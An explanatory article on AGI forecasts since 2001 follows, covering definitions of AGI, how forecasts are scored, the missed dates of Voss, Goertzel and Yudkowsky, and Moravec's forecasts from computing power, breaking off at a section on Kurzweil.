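# Near-term AGI timelines: forecasts since 2001, how they compare with events, and whether a first prototype is feasible within five years

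## What counts as AGI, as a first prototype, and as a correct forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, such as reasoning, holding a conversation, planning a trip or learning a new job. Narrow AI does one kind of thing. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human champion but can do nothing else. Since about 2001, researchers, company founders and forecasters have predicted dates for the arrival of AGI, some only three to six years ahead. Some base their dates on their own plans for building it, and others on the growth of computing power, surveys of researchers, measured trends in what AI can do, or models in which AI speeds up AI research.

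Comparing a forecast date with events requires knowing which event the forecaster meant and how sure they were. Many forecasters leave one or both unclear.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in nearly any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not need to be conscious or to work like a brain, so long as they could replace one. The paper soon fell into obscurity, according to the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

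The term that caught on came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin had a collection of papers on ambitious AI projects. Their working title, "Real AI", was likely to annoy colleagues. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for better ideas, and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who also worked on the book, told Camille Morhardt in an interview for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together. None of them knew of Gubrud's paper.

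A small research community then formed around the name. Goertzel helped to organise a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he realised at the workshop how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations.

Legg had thought of AGI as the name of a field of study, but he recalled in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that people online soon began asking when "we will have AGI". Answering that question requires a more precise definition than naming a field does. The book defined AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve ones it did not know about when it was built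 (quoted in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Kahn points out that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count.

### The events that forecasters date

The lowest bar in common use is also one of the most concrete. At the end of 2011 Legg wrote that he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" before human-level AGI. He listed what it would have:

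- basic vision
- basic sound processing
- basic movement control
- basic language abilities
- the ability to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones

The system would have to mostly learn the first four rather than have programmers write them in. Nothing on the list requires it to be as good as a person.

Legg now uses the term *minimal AGI* for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. On a podcast, he described a two-stage test for it. Testers first give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically perform. The system fails if it falls short of that level on any task. If it passes, a team of people gets a month or more to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and they may inspect the system's internals. If they find none, Legg would say that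 minimal AGI has arrived for most practical purposes.

"Typically" leaves the standard of comparison open, because people differ so much. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard. Burnell and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg, would instead rank a system against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on ten faculties ranging from perception and memory to social cognition. Kahn takes their threshold for AGI to be a score above the sample's median on all ten. Far fewer than half of the people in the sample would meet that threshold, because someone above the median in memory is often below it in something else.

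*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) has had two different meanings in surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's polls of researchers from 2012 and 2013, defines it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is close to minimal AGI, except that many professions also require manual work.

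*Full AGI*, also Legg's term, covers everything human cognition can achieve, including the work of exceptional people, such as new theories in physics and great symphonies. A system could reach the minimal level and still fall well short of full AGI, since most people never produce a new theory in physics. Superintelligence is the level beyond full AGI. Legg says he has tried several definitions of it and found serious problems with all of them.

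AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, defined HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The fuller wording, reprinted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. So HLMI could exist while most people still had their jobs. But "every task" includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work, and "more cheaply" adds a cost condition that Legg's definitions lack.

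The same surveys include a separate question about *full automation of labour*, the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Respondents have dated it decades later than HLMI, although in principle it should require little more, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

Companies have also defined AGI in terms of work and money. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports that Kahn cites, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

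A *first prototype* of AGI is the earliest system with general ability. It can be slow, costly or below expert level, and it need not be a product anyone would buy. The definition excludes a collection of separate programs that each do one job well, and any system with a large gap in its abilities, such as being unable to learn anything that takes longer than a day.

### One system under several definitions

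A hypothetical system works entirely through a computer. It can see the screen, hear, speak, and do any cognitive task that an adult can typically do, including learning an unfamiliar job over several months. It never does anything brilliant, has never controlled a body of any kind, and costs $400 in computing per hour of work.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Proto-AGI (Legg, 2011) | No: it lacks movement control |
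| Minimal AGI | Yes |
| First prototype | Yes |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Doubtful: too many professions need hands |
| Full AGI | No: it cannot match exceptional people |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | No: it cannot do physical work, and it costs more than most workers |
| Full automation of labour | No, for the same reasons |

In the top row, the system meets a demanding definition but fails an easier one, because Legg's 2011 list included a body and his later definition is about cognition. The definitions can therefore be ordered only roughly by difficulty. Older practical tests also give mixed results. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a "coffee test", in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and a test of Goertzel's in which a robot has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The imagined system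 could do the coursework but would fail the coffee test.

An AI could just as easily pass a test about money and fall short of minimal AGI. When the host of the DeepMind podcast raised the idea of an AI that turns a small stake into a million dollars, Legg replied that a trading algorithm might manage that and be useless at everything else. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the interviewer Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI". Fridman's test was also about money: he had defined AGI as AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang noted that Fridman had not said the company had to stay that valuable. Kahn reports that in the same conversation Huang put the chance of 100,000 of today's AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

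If one person says 2029 and another says 2045, they may not disagree at all, because the first may be dating minimal AGI and the second HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. Legg says he often finds such differences in definition when he talks to people whose dates differ from his, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. Loose definitions also let a forecaster whose year has passed claim success by choosing a weaker definition that some existing system meets.

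### A date stands for a spread of probability

Few people who name a year for AGI are certain of it. If they think it through, they spread their probabilities over many years. The invented forecast below allows only six possible years, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 25% | 35% |
| 2031 | 10% | 45% |
| 2034 | 20% | 65% |
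| 2040 | 20% | 85% |
| 2050 | 15% | 100% |

Three different years could serve as this person's "date for AGI". The **mode** is the single most likely year, 2029. The **median** is the year in which the running total reaches 50%, so that AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then: 2034. The **mean** is the average of the years, each weighted by its probability:

0.10 × 2028 + 0.25 × 2029 + 0.10 × 2031 + 0.20 × 2034 + 0.20 × 2040 + 0.15 × 2050 ≈ 2035

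The mode is earlier than the mean because the distribution is skewed. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive decades after the mode, and those later years together hold a good deal of probability even though each is less likely than the mode. Legg's forecast in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a December 2009 blog post, had this shape, with a mode of about 2025 and a mean of 2028.

The mean is also the most sensitive of the three to very late dates. Moving the last 15% of the probability from 2050 to 2100 raises the mean by seven and a half years, to about 2043, but doesn't change the median or the mode. A forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive has no mean, but can still have a median. That is one reason to prefer medians when comparing forecasts. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, and the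 50% year is the respondent's median.

Counting from December 2026, "within five years" means by the end of 2031. The invented forecaster gives AGI a 45% probability of arriving by then, and can therefore consistently say that 2029 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably not arrive within five years. A headline that reported only the first claim would mislead readers.

### How to tell whether a forecast was right

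A flat prediction is the simplest to judge. If someone predicts "AGI by 2025", defines AGI, and 2025 ends without it, the prediction was wrong. Even with a definition, people may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When Legg gave his forecast in 2009, he also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did.

A median is harder. When a forecaster's median year passes without AGI, that is mild evidence against the forecast and no more, since the forecaster gave even odds to a later date. What observers can score is the probability the forecaster gave to a definite event by a definite deadline. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

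Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Suppose two people gave probabilities for AGI by the end of 2025, and it did not arrive:

- The one who said 70% scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49.
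- The one who said 10% scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.

Had AGI arrived, they would have scored 0.09 and 0.81.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance. Reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 0% gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20, which is worse.

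A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a sensible forecast can be unlucky, so calibration is measured over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they called 70% likely happen, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Ten forecasts are too few to judge this. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent predictions at 70%, between five and nine of them will come true about 92% of the time, so a result of five out of ten doesn't show poor calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be uninformative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

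AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so this kind of scoring suits it badly. Asking about a new deadline each year does not solve the problem, because "not by 2020" and "not by 2021" are nearly the same observation. The lowest probability also always gets the best score until AGI arrives. Someone who says 0% every year will beat every more careful forecaster up to that point, and then be completely wrong. People deciding whose AGI dates to trust therefore look at how the same forecasters did on nearer questions that have already been resolved, such as test scores or company revenues. They also consult superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. Both approaches assume that skill at near questions carries over to a distant and unprecedented one.

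## Forecasts by people building AGI, 2001 to 2012

In the 2000s, several people who were trying to build AGI said when they expected it to arrive. Three of them described their designs in enough detail to compare with later events: Peter Voss, who ran a start-up called Adaptive AI; Ben Goertzel, who led a project called Novamente; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI) in 2000. Yudkowsky gave a date for "the Singularity", by which he meant the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence.

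People building AGI reached their dates in roughly the same way. They listed the parts that a mind needs, argued that each part already existed or nearly did, and estimated how long a team would take to put the parts together. They often added that the estimate held only if someone paid for the team.

Engineers estimate the cost and time of a bridge in much the same way, and it works tolerably well because other people have built similar bridges. Nobody had built an AGI, so nobody could check that the list of parts was complete or that each part would work well enough when connected to the rest. If a design has ten parts, the builder is 90% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are good enough is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even if no part is missing from the list. A schedule that allows only for assembly leaves no time to improve the parts, although there is a 65%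 chance that at least one of them isn't good enough.

### Voss and the prototype on one PC

Voss founded Adaptive AI in 2001 and described its design a year later, in a chapter for the book that gave AGI its name. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. He thought it came from a few basic abilities working closely together. The system had to be able to:

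- remember and recognise patterns in what it senses
- relate those patterns to one another
- learn and carry out actions
- use feedback about whether it is reaching its goals
- adjust its own settings, such as how readily it explores

Voss held that language, logic and abstract thought would grow out of these and needed no further basic mechanisms. He argued that studies of genetics, evolution and child development show only small differences between humans and the higher animals. He therefore thought the hard part was to match the learning ability of an ape or a young child, and that working on language at this stage would be "a costly sideshow".

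The design centred on a single network of nodes and links. Each node held a pattern, a list of numbers describing the features of something the system had sensed, with some tolerance for variation. The system compared each new pattern with the stored ones. If the new pattern fell within the tolerance of a stored one, the system merged the two by slightly adjusting the stored values. It deleted patterns that turned out not to matter. Links joined patterns that had occurred together, in sequence or close by in space, and activating one node made the nodes linked to it easier to activate. Seeing a kitchen, for example, would make the system quicker to recognise a kettle. Separate modules handled sensing and acting, and another let the system monitor and change its own settings.

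Voss planned to test all this in simple two-dimensional simulated worlds. In the first test, the system would learn what a secure building normally looks like and raise an alarm when something changed. In another, it would move an "eye" in response to spoken commands and name at least a hundred objects. In the last, it would search a maze for hidden rewards while avoiding obstacles. Voss conceded that other programs had done all these things many times. His system would be new because it would do them without task-specific programming.

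The prototype ran on an ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. Voss expected a human-level system to need "very substantial resources", but he thought the prototype could prove the idea first. He gave little detail about the gap between the two. The chapter's list of future work includes most of what separates a maze explorer from a person, but it covers deduction, abstract concepts, language and learning to solve problems only briefly.

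Three years later, in a December 2005 lecture published the next year, Voss (2006) argued that "No fundamental technology still needs to be invented." He was convinced that AGI would come in less than ten years, or before the end of 2015. His own company projected three to six years, or between the end of 2008 and the end of 2011. He can't defend these dates by adopting a weak definition of AGI, because he expected the result to be "substantially more capable than humans" at purely cognitive tasks. He thought a system that was merely ready to learn would take months to reach that level.

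In 2008, the first year of that three-to-six-year window, Voss founded Smart Action, a company that used his software to automate telephone calls. His next company, Aigo.ai, sells what he calls a "chatbot with a brain"; Morhardt mentions the flower retailer 1-800-Flowers as a customer. According to a profile of Voss from The Atlas Society, the Aigo software has replaced thousands of call-centre agents. The software is in commercial use, but answering customers' calls is a much narrower job than the one he had forecast. He had warned in 2002 that commercial considerations sometimes divert AGI projects.

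Voss's confidence about the date seems to have fallen for a while. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, introduced an interview with him as covering "his [revised] optimism" about the timeline. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, judged that there had been "little demonstrable progress" towards AGI in the two decades since the term appeared, and they included ChatGPT in that judgement. Nearly all of Voss's own work on AGI dates from those two decades.

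### Goertzel, Novamente and the virtual baby

Goertzel (2007) compared two routes to AGI in a lecture that appeared early that year. The first was to work out how the brain produces intelligence and copy those processes. He thought this would take until about 2040, because neuroscience had not yet explained higher-level thinking. The second was to borrow ideas from cognitive science but use whatever algorithms worked. He thought powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020 if someone made a concerted effort to fund this route. He admitted that the date would seem arbitrary and said that it had "a nice ring to it". He said his own project might take only five years, "if we got enough funding and everything went right".

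Novamente was a large C++ program that combined two styles of AI. Voss, who compared it with his own system in 2002, described a network in which activation spreads from node to node, much as in his design. Novamente also had explicit statements about logic, cause, space and time. Goertzel wanted both because he thought a mind needs several kinds of memory, among them facts, skills, past events, sensory impressions, and goals and attention. All of them would share one store of knowledge, so that a process that got stuck could draw on the others, which he called "cognitive synergy".

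Voss and Legg, who together wrote that part of the chapter, saw the explicit logic as a weakness because symbols and rules supplied by programmers may have meaning only to the programmers. A program given lists of facts about cats, for instance, may not have much idea of what a cat is if it has never seen or dealt with one. Voss and Goertzel both believed that the necessary parts were within reach, but they disagreed about what the parts were. At least one of their lists of parts had to be wrong or incomplete, and in 2007 no experiment had shown which.

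Goertzel planned to give the symbols meaning by raising the system like a child. The program controlled a human-like figure in a simulated 3D world built with video game software. A human teacher controlled a second figure and could also type messages to the program. At the time of the lecture, the lessons were playing fetch and remembering that a hidden object still exists, which babies master in their first year or so. Goertzel said the simulation was just getting started and still had bugs.

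He also reported that the team had implemented perhaps 40% of the software. Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only recently acquired three full-time staff. At the same average pace, the other 60% would have taken about eight more years. With more people, five years was not an absurd estimate for writing the remaining code. But the 40% measured only how much of Goertzel's design had been implemented, and nobody knew whether the finished system would be able to think, or even hold a conversation.

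In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the Singularity Summit in 2009 he said he had seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009), whose blogger added that the ten-year figure had come with the caveat "if we really tried". Goertzel ended the 2009 talk by asking for money and C++ programmers. Both talks pointed to 2016.

In 2008 he and his colleagues released much of their code as OpenCog, an open-source project. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) set out a theory and a roadmap for the same general approach, with the goal of reaching human-level AGI and then going beyond it. Hyperon, a later rewrite of OpenCog with its own programming language, continues the work. None of these systems has become AGI. At a conference in Panama in early 2024, eighteen years after the first countdown began, Goertzel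 said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032.

### Yudkowsky's target dates

Yudkowsky's dates are harder to interpret because he mixed forecasts with goals. He calculated his first, in 1996, from computer hardware, a method shared by Ray Kurzweil and Legg. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives the result as 2021. By September 1999 he was using 2020. When someone on a mailing list asked where that figure came from, Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Re: Singularity?* that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things". He would have liked to finish by 2005. A month later, in *The next 100 months* (1999), he imagined the Singularity Institute testing an AI in July 2007, on a day when people everywhere donated their spare computing power.

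*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), published on 1 January 2000, set out a full plan with fourteen technical stages, which Yudkowsky had worked out backwards from the last. The first was Flare, a new programming language in which programs could easily annotate code and data, including their own. The second was Aicore, a general reasoning system that programmers could extend with a module for each subject. A cash flow module, for example, would let Aicore represent a company's payments, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to a goal, and invent a better arrangement.

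Yudkowsky expected the early products to help people write and debug software. Since companies spent huge sums on software, he expected them to buy these tools and the resulting industry to pay for better ones. Eventually an AI would program well enough to improve its own code, and each improved version would make further improvements until the AI passed human ability. He called such a system a "seed AI".

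Yudkowsky had no finished design for any of this. Flare consisted of about half a megabyte of notes, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". His budget was about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. That would pay him to work on Aicore and one developer to work on Flare. He thought two programmers were unlikely to reach the Singularity but could build something that would attract more money and people.

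The plan's target was 2010, with 2005 preferred. Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date". He chose it because he feared that somebody would develop weapons based on nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, and he wanted a friendly superintelligence to arrive first. He still estimated that, without his project, AI would arrive in 2020 at the current rate of progress. The 2010 target shows what he considered achievable, but it is unfair to count it as a failed forecast.

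Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, moved his expected date closer to his target, to 2008, with a range that still ran to 2020. He wrote that this was mainly because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary networked computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A brain cell can fire only about 200 times a second, so he argued that the brain uses vast numbers of cells at once to do work that a fast chip could do one step at a time.

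In October 2001, Yudkowsky attached a probability to his forecast. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, he put 90% on the years 2005 to 2020, or 2005 to 2025 if nobody organised a drive for the Singularity. He called 2050 "absurd", but accepted that he might be mistaken ("If I'm wrong, I'm wrong"). Unlike Voss's and Goertzel's forecasts, this one is precise enough to score. It gave the event at least a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2020, and the event did not happen. That gives a Brier score of at least 0.81, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The longer version, to 2025, failed too.

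The institute never completed Flare or Aicore. Over the next few years it turned from building a smarter-than-human AI to working out how to make one safe. In *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (2006), Yudkowsky described popular futurism as "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it". He later disowned everything he had written up to 2001.

### How the designs compare with large neural networks

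The general-purpose AI systems of the 2020s came from a different line of work. Engineers set up a very large neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, then show it examples and measure its errors. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts all the strengths slightly. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns mostly by predicting the next piece of a text.

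Voss called back-propagation one of the most powerful training methods, but he considered it poorly suited to incremental learning and complained that it took attention away from better ideas. Most of his main design choices were the opposite of the ones that later succeeded.

| | Voss's design | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| When it learns | Continuously, while in use | Mostly in long training runs before use |
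| How it learns | Stores and merges patterns | Back-propagation |
| Structure of the network | Changes as it learns | Fixed before training |
| Source of data | The system chooses what to sense | Mostly text that people wrote and engineers selected |
| Place of language | Near the end | At the start |
| Hardware for a first version | One PC | Many specialised chips |

The assumption that matters most for the forecast is where language comes in the order of development. Voss listed attempts to get "meaningful conversation from an isolated network of symbols" among the field's costly disappointments. Language models learned to hold conversations from text, without first growing up in a simulated world or passing through the animal-level stage that Voss thought had to come first. Whether they understand what they discuss is a separate question. Goertzel's virtual baby rested on a similar assumption.

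Yudkowsky went wrong in another way, by expecting seed AI to require a great deal of brilliant hand-written code. He wrote in his plan that it was "not a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Next-word prediction is a very simple principle, and most of the progress since 2012 has come from applying such principles with more hardware and data.

The amount of hardware would have surprised all three. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Storing them at two bytes each takes 350 gigabytes, nearly 700 times the memory of Voss's PC, and training the model took far more computing than running it. Voss's PC was for a proof of concept, but a designer working at that scale could not have discovered that some abilities appear only in networks thousands of times larger.

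Voss was partly right that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. Back-propagation was popular by the late 1980s, and neural networks are older still. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and it was one of many inventions that made very large networks practical to train. Voss had also decided against the older technology that turned out to matter. If a builder picks the wrong parts, the schedule for assembling them has little to do with when AGI arrives, even if most of the parts needed already exist.

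The builders also got some things right. Voss insisted that a general system should learn its knowledge instead of having programmers enter it, and should represent concepts as long lists of numbers. Language models do both. Yudkowsky expected AI's first practical use to be as a tool for programmers, and coding has become one of its largest commercial uses. In the same lecture, Goertzel (2007) estimated that perhaps 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference wanted to talk about human-level general intelligence. His best prediction was that research on it would revive within 5 to 15 years, and he thought one exciting announcement would be enough for the field to "really explode". The revival came within that period, though it was started by neural networks rather than Novamente.

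*Futurist Thought and Singularity* (2010) argues that existing computers and the growing stock of open-source software components should be enough for general AI. In a note from May 2020, its author concedes that the Singularity had "obviously" not happened and that the deep learning revolution had happened instead.

### Does the lack of money excuse the missed dates?

The builders could respond that they were never given the resources. AGI was certainly neglected in the 2000s. Voss estimated, half-jokingly, that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest thought a human-level machine was impossible or very far off, 80% of those who remained worked on narrow projects, and 80% of the last group had a poor theory. That leaves 0.2⁴, or one researcher in 625. Goertzel had customers, including the US National Institutes of Health and US Army intelligence, but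 they wanted data analysis and language processing. He said none of them would pay for the "long and difficult process" of building a system that could understand itself.

How much this excuses depends on what each of them had promised.

| Forecast or target | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Voss, December 2005 | Before the end of 2015 | None stated |
| Voss's company, same lecture | End of 2008 to end of 2011 | None stated |
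| Goertzel, early 2007 | 2020 | A concerted effort to fund the field |
| Goertzel, for Novamente | About 2012 | Enough money, and everything goes right |
| Goertzel's countdown, 2006 and 2009 | 2016 | "If we really tried" |
| Yudkowsky's target, January 2000 | 2010 | Work starts soon |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | 2005 to 2020, with 90% probability | An organised drive, or else up to 2025 |

A lack of funding doesn't excuse Voss's forecasts. He gave his dates without a condition, three years after complaining in print that AGI research had too little funding, so he should have allowed for the shortage. It doesn't excuse Yudkowsky's 90% forecast either, because he had added five years to allow for the absence of an organised effort, and those years have also passed.

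Goertzel's forecasts do depend on money, so they need more care. "AGI by 2012 if we get enough funding" says nothing about a world in which the funding doesn't come. If it doesn't, the forecast was never put to the test, and no one can call it right or wrong. A listener who wanted to know when to expect AGI needed the chance of the money arriving as well:

P(AGI by the date) = P(money) × P(AGI, given money) + P(no money) × P(AGI, given no money)

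Suppose, with invented numbers, that the funding had a 10% chance of arriving, and that AGI within five years had a 50% chance with it and a 1% chance without it. The overall probability of AGI would be 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 6%. Someone who sincerely believed those odds could say that AGI was five years away with enough funding and leave an audience thinking it was likely. The conditional claim would be honest, but the audience would also need to know the overall probability.

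Goertzel also did not say in the lecture how much money would be enough. The condition that "everything went right" meant that no outcome could disprove the forecast, because any failure would show that something had gone wrong. If AGI is ten years away once people really try, the ten years should begin when they start trying. But by 2009 Goertzel was still asking for money and had already subtracted three years. He was treating 2016 as a date on the calendar, and on that reading the forecast was wrong.

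Money did come to the field later. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, OpenAI started the next year with pledges of $1 billion, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. All of this went to computer-science approaches, as Goertzel's 2020 forecast required, but AGI did not arrive by 2020. His defenders could argue that the effort began too late, since the forecast allowed about fourteen years, which would run to 2028 if counted from 2014. That is a fair reading, but the forecast's condition is too vague to settle whether the fourteen years began in 2007, in 2014 or not at all, which makes the deadline easy to postpone.

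Goertzel's own design got a smaller test after December 2017, when SingularityNET, a company he had co-founded to run an online marketplace for AI services, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. The company became the main backer of OpenCog and Hyperon. Nine years later, those projects have not produced AGI. This counts against the five-year estimate. It isn't decisive, because part of the money went to the marketplace and Goertzel had never said $36 million would be enough.

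Neural-network researchers had also spent decades out of fashion. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, and it won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their small company within months, and much larger investments followed. Voss had hoped to win people over in a similar way, with a cheap prototype that performed well. Adaptive AI, Novamente and the Singularity Institute never produced a result that outsiders found as convincing. The money never came partly because investors had seen no such result, so the lack of funding can't fully explain why the projects failed.

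## Forecasts from computing power

The human brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. A forecaster can estimate that amount and work out when people will be able to afford it, without listing the parts of a mind. Yudkowsky's first date came from this method, and the same reasoning produced two of the field's best-known dates, Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and Shane Legg's 2028.

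### From the retina to a date

The calculation takes three numbers: the computation a brain does each second, the computation that a chosen budget buys today, and the time it takes for that second number to double. Then

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computation required ÷ computation available)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap between an affordable computer and a brain. If the brain does 1,024 times as much computation, that number is ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

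The brain's computation is the hardest of the three to estimate. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked it out from the eye. The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eyeball, detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the two:

- The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points.
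- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per point.
- Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina. It also leaves only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was relying on efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

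Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check does little to support his figure.

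Moravec's paper gives 500 MIPS as the computing power available to individual AI programs in 1998. The brain estimate of 100,000,000 MIPS is 200,000 times larger, a gap of 17.6 doublings. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At one doubling every 18 months, closing the gap takes 17.6 × 1.5 ≈ 26 years, which gives 2024. The table also shows the dates if the brain estimate is a thousand times too high or too low.

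| Doubling time | Brain does 10¹¹ a second | Brain does 10¹⁴ a second | Brain does 10¹⁷ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2006 | 2016 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2009 | 2024 | 2039 |
| 24 months | 2013 | 2033 | 2053 |

A thousandfold error shifts a forecast by about ten doublings, or 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months. The shift is much smaller when growth is fast. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by 80,000 Hours, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that pace, ten doublings take less than six years.

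Errors of this size are quite possible. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his own estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold. In the 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³, and in the 1990s he scaled up by volume and got 10¹⁴. After the last change he still expected cheap hardware in about 2030, because the price of computing had meanwhile fallen faster than before.

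The assumed budget can affect a forecast as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 1970s, Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach his target for computing power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In 1998, supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were within a factor of 100 of his new target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He still dated human-like machines to the 2020s, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person. His date assumed that the price would first fall to $1,000, a further factor of 20,000, which requires about 14 more doublings of computing power per dollar.

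Companies have since spent far more than $20 million on training a single AI system, because a company that can sell millions of copies can afford a very expensive original. Moravec predicted such copying in the same paper. He expected large computers "at the factory" to do the learning, and makers to then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines.

His forecast that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 was right, if graphics chips count. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card for video games that does about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, though it is less flexible than the general-purpose computer he had in mind. He expected machines to equal people some time after the hardware was ready, because they would need until about the middle of the century to master the hardest human skills, which he took to be moving around, hand-eye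 coordination and dealing with other people.

### Kurzweil's 2029

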